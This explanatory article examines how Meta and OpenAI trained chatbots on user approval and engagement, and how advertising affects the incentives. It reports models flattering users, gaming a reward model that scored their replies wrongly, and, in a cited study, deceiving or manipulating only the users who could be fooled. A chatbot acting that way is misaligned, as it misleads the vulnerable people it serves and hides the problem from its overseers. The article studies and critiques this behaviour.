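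The researchers then built a reward model, a program that scores replies so that a chatbot can learn from the scores. They trained a small language model on a million replies from real conversations, including 100,000 with hearts, to estimate the chance that a reply would get one. It scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85 per cent of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot also predicted the change in hearts from users in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95.

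The researchers then trained three versions of a larger model. They rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, and two of them for predicted hearts as well. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the one with the best score. In a live test, the researchers randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million messages.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
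|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by up to 28 per cent, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The reward model distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual replies, so Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for tone and style.

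The version with the most weight on hearts also began saying goodbye for no reason, for instance when a user typed gibberish. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

The chatbot's repeated goodbyes seem unlikely to hold people's attention. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, but they report no retention results from the live test. The share of replies with a heart rose by 0.028 percentage points, which by their own figures would predict a rise of only about 0.02 per cent in the odds of staying. The experiment therefore shows that Meta successfully trained a chatbot to please its users, but not that this kept them longer.

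### Fifteen versions of a companion

The second project had a more direct aim. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They define their goal as improving the breadth and depth of users' engagement:

breadth = average share of days on which a user engaged,

depth = total engagement / number of users who engaged at all.

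Total engagement might be the number of messages sent, for example. As with the ratings of cooking videos, depth could rise just because the least active users left. But breadth would then fall, so a model that raises both has probably done more than drive away those users.

A company can't train a model on these numbers directly, because it learns them only after release and can't calculate how a small change in the model would affect them. Nie and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict which of two replies annotators would choose as more engaging. They then trained the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly, and compared it with the previous version in a seven-day test on real users. They used conversations with the new version as material for the next round.

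They developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Of the eight they tested after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised engagement. The largest gain in engagement depth was 19.4 per cent. The table shows two of the more successful versions and the one that did not raise engagement.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
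| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Some gains came from new features. Letting the characters send unrequested pictures helped raise breadth by another 2.1 per cent.

Version 12 failed because the researchers had trained it too heavily on the reward model's scores. On users' conversations, the reward model scored Version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, but on conversations with internal testers it did so in only 43.7 per cent. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The researchers concluded that it had learned to produce replies that the reward model wrongly scored highly, and they decided to keep the rate at which a new version outscored the previous one below 65 per cent.

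### Misleading goodbyes

Nie and colleagues also tried predicting how users would react to a reply, such as by answering within ten minutes or giving a heart or thumbs up. They found these signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question but a thumbs up to the final answer, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had very different approval rates from others, so the model could predict approval well from the kind of conversation while ignoring the quality of the reply. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier.

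The bias that most encouraged flattery arose because users typically gave a thumbs up as they were leaving, when compliments and good wishes are common. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 replies come at the end of a conversation, and users approve 5 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the rest, whatever the replies contain. Half of the final replies include "have a good night", as do nine of the others. Users then approve about 4.4 per cent of the replies with the phrase and 1.2 per cent of those without it. Although the phrase has no effect on users, a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score replies that include it higher, because they are more than three times as likely to be approved.

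The researchers therefore kept the annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up only to help choose which replies to train on.

This solved a problem for Meta more than for its users. The annotators still judged which reply was more engaging, and the live tests still measured success by engagement. The other measures the researchers highlight include emojis, refusals, preachiness and positive sentiment, but not whether the characters agreed with users' mistakes. Preachy replies became less common, which users may well want on reflection. But none of these measures shows whether people valued the extra conversation and, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, neither does an 18 per cent rise in depth.

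### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with approval, but released the resulting model to everyone. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

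OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from users. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

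OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released it, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if tests on users look good.

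OpenAI's own account presents the episode as a mistake in measurement. The quick reversal supports that, since a company that wanted to keep the flattery would probably not have withdrawn it within days of release. But the episode also shows how a company can amplify a bias without meaning to. Users' liking for agreement affected the training and then the test that was supposed to catch errors in it. OpenAI considers "usage patterns" alongside ratings in such tests, but doesn't say how much weight it gives them.

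### What the companies say they optimise

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI played down time spent and clicks as measures of success, and argued that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it had changed how it uses feedback. But it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

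OpenAI's promise in January 2026 not to optimise for time spent doesn't cover return visits. These are probably a better measure of usefulness than time spent, since people have more chance to reconsider between visits than during one. Optimising for return visits can still reward flattery, if people come back because the chatbot takes their side. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users, and attributes the growth to a cycle of computing power, research, products and monetisation.

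Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, wrote in a January 2026 constitution for its models that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone's well-being is. The constitution describes how the company wants Claude to behave, but not which measures of use it tracks. Google's plans for advertising in its Gemini chatbot are clearer than its training targets. Brady and Finkel report in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that Google has told advertisers it intends to bring ads to Gemini in 2026.

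### Advertising in chatbots

ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. By 21 October the ads had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, though AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate that about 60,000 were active in early October. OpenAI has also begun testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

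OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it keeps conversations private from advertisers, and that it labels ads clearly. The labels have become harder to notice. AdExchanger reports that ads used to appear in a shaded box with "sponsored" prominently at the top, and now have no box and a small label off to one side. An OpenAI spokesperson told the publication that people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad. The rough test for exploiting a bias is whether the company would still prefer the new design if every user noticed the label. OpenAI might, if it just finds the design neater, and the change alone doesn't show why OpenAI made it.

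Brady and Finkel, who study polarisation at Northwestern University, think the promise about answers doesn't address the main problem. They argue that a business that depends on engagement will gradually favour whatever keeps people coming back, without anyone deciding to make the product worse. They compare this to Facebook, which didn't set out to polarise its users either. They think advertising gives a company an extra reason to keep a chatbot's tendency to flatter, because users who are told they are right will stay longer.

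Their argument is an analogy and doesn't show that ads have already changed ChatGPT. It also assumes that pleasing people lengthens conversations, whereas Meta's chatbot became more popular and tried to end them. OpenAI's ads also depend on what people talk about. In January, OpenAI planned to place them below answers when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation, and to keep them away from health, mental health and politics. Under those rules, an hour spent sympathising with a depressed user would use computing power and bring in no advertising revenue, while a two-minute question about hotels might bring in some. The sympathy would bring in revenue only if it got him into the habit of using ChatGPT and he later asked it about hotels too.

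Some ChatGPT users suspect that its closing offers, such as "Would you like me to...", are there to maximise engagement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. One user with health anxiety complained that these offers could make a cycle of worry worse. Others wanted affirmation, especially when they were isolated or coping with trauma. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the study can't show how common these views are. Users also can't see why a company trained its chatbot to make such offers.

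### Finding the users who can be fooled

A company could do harm by training on feedback even if most users responded sensibly. In a 2024 study, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to win it through manipulation or deception. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

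Suppose half of all users approve of an honest reply (the numbers here are invented). Manipulation raises approval to 90 per cent among the 2 per cent of users who fall for it, and lowers it to 10 per cent among the rest. Manipulating everyone would cut overall approval from 50 per cent to about 12, but manipulating only the 2 per cent who fall for it would raise it to 50.8. A company that looked at the average would see a slight improvement, and one that inspected a few dozen conversations would probably see nothing wrong.

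Williams and colleagues also tried remedies, such as further safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies. These helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

Because the users were simulated, the results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens. Meta's experiment with hearts later tested a similar method on real people and found sudden goodbyes and a cheerier tone, but no targeted manipulation. However, Han and colleagues compared results by type of conversation, not by how easily people were misled, and averages over a million messages could easily hide a pattern affecting two users in 100.

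### Training for long-term well-being

If approval is the wrong target, a company might instead train its chatbot to improve how users fare later. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode trained this way. They would keep ordinary training for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge an answer immediately.

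One example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening. Repeated over several weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, but a reward calculated separately for each reply won't reflect that harm.

Anderson and colleagues describe several possible training rewards. The cheapest would score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. A more expensive one would train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive would follow people up after days or weeks and favour conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity. Users could choose whether the chatbot should do as they ask, think a problem through with them or challenge them like a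 coach. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

Follow-up surveys would be sparse and intrusive, and a company would be deciding what counts as a good life. The researchers answer that people would opt in, and that companies already shape users' lives through engagement targets that nobody audits. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people. They also argue that better menus and warnings would not be enough, because these will keep conflicting with a model that the company has trained to seek approval.

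The proposal has two problems. A naive user who takes flattery for honesty has no reason to choose the coach. A chatbot can also influence regret. A man who ends a friendship on its advice may feel no regret because the chatbot assured him for a month that he was right, so training for low regret could reward those assurances. Carroll and colleagues found the same danger in judging a system by the user's final preferences. Measures that depend less on the user's opinion, such as whether he is sleeping better, would help but are harder to collect.

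A company also has little reason to build a mode that people use less, unless the mode leads them to keep paying. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose whether they optimise each mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, so that outsiders can check this against how the model behaves.

### Has a company knowingly kept a bias?

Meta has optimised a chatbot for engagement, according to its own staff. In the *CharacterFlywheel* project, they stated that goal, measured progress towards it and released the resulting models. The evidence against OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI has trained on users' approval and tracks whether they return, but it denies optimising for time spent, and none of the documents described here contradicts that. Advertising gives OpenAI a stronger incentive to raise engagement than it had before, and would do the same for Google. None of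 these documents describes Google or Anthropic training on users' reactions.

A company can optimise for engagement without deciding to keep a bias. The closest case to such a decision concerns refusals in Meta's project on hearts. Users rarely gave a heart to a reply that refused their request, even when the refusal was right, and the reward model learned to score refusals lower. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the data responsible, but this helped only a little. They then left most of it in to keep the training simple, and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate. It didn't fully compensate, and safety violations rose from 11.4 per cent to nearly 13. The researchers knew about a bias in users' reactions and accepted some of its effects, but they gave a technical reason and published the results.

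OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts also isn't clear evidence that a company kept a chatbot flattering to retain users. The testers hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI reversed the update after identifying it. Clearer evidence would be a record of a company testing a less flattering chatbot, finding that it corrected more of its users' mistakes but that fewer of them came back, and keeping the flattering one for that reason. None of these documents contains such a record.
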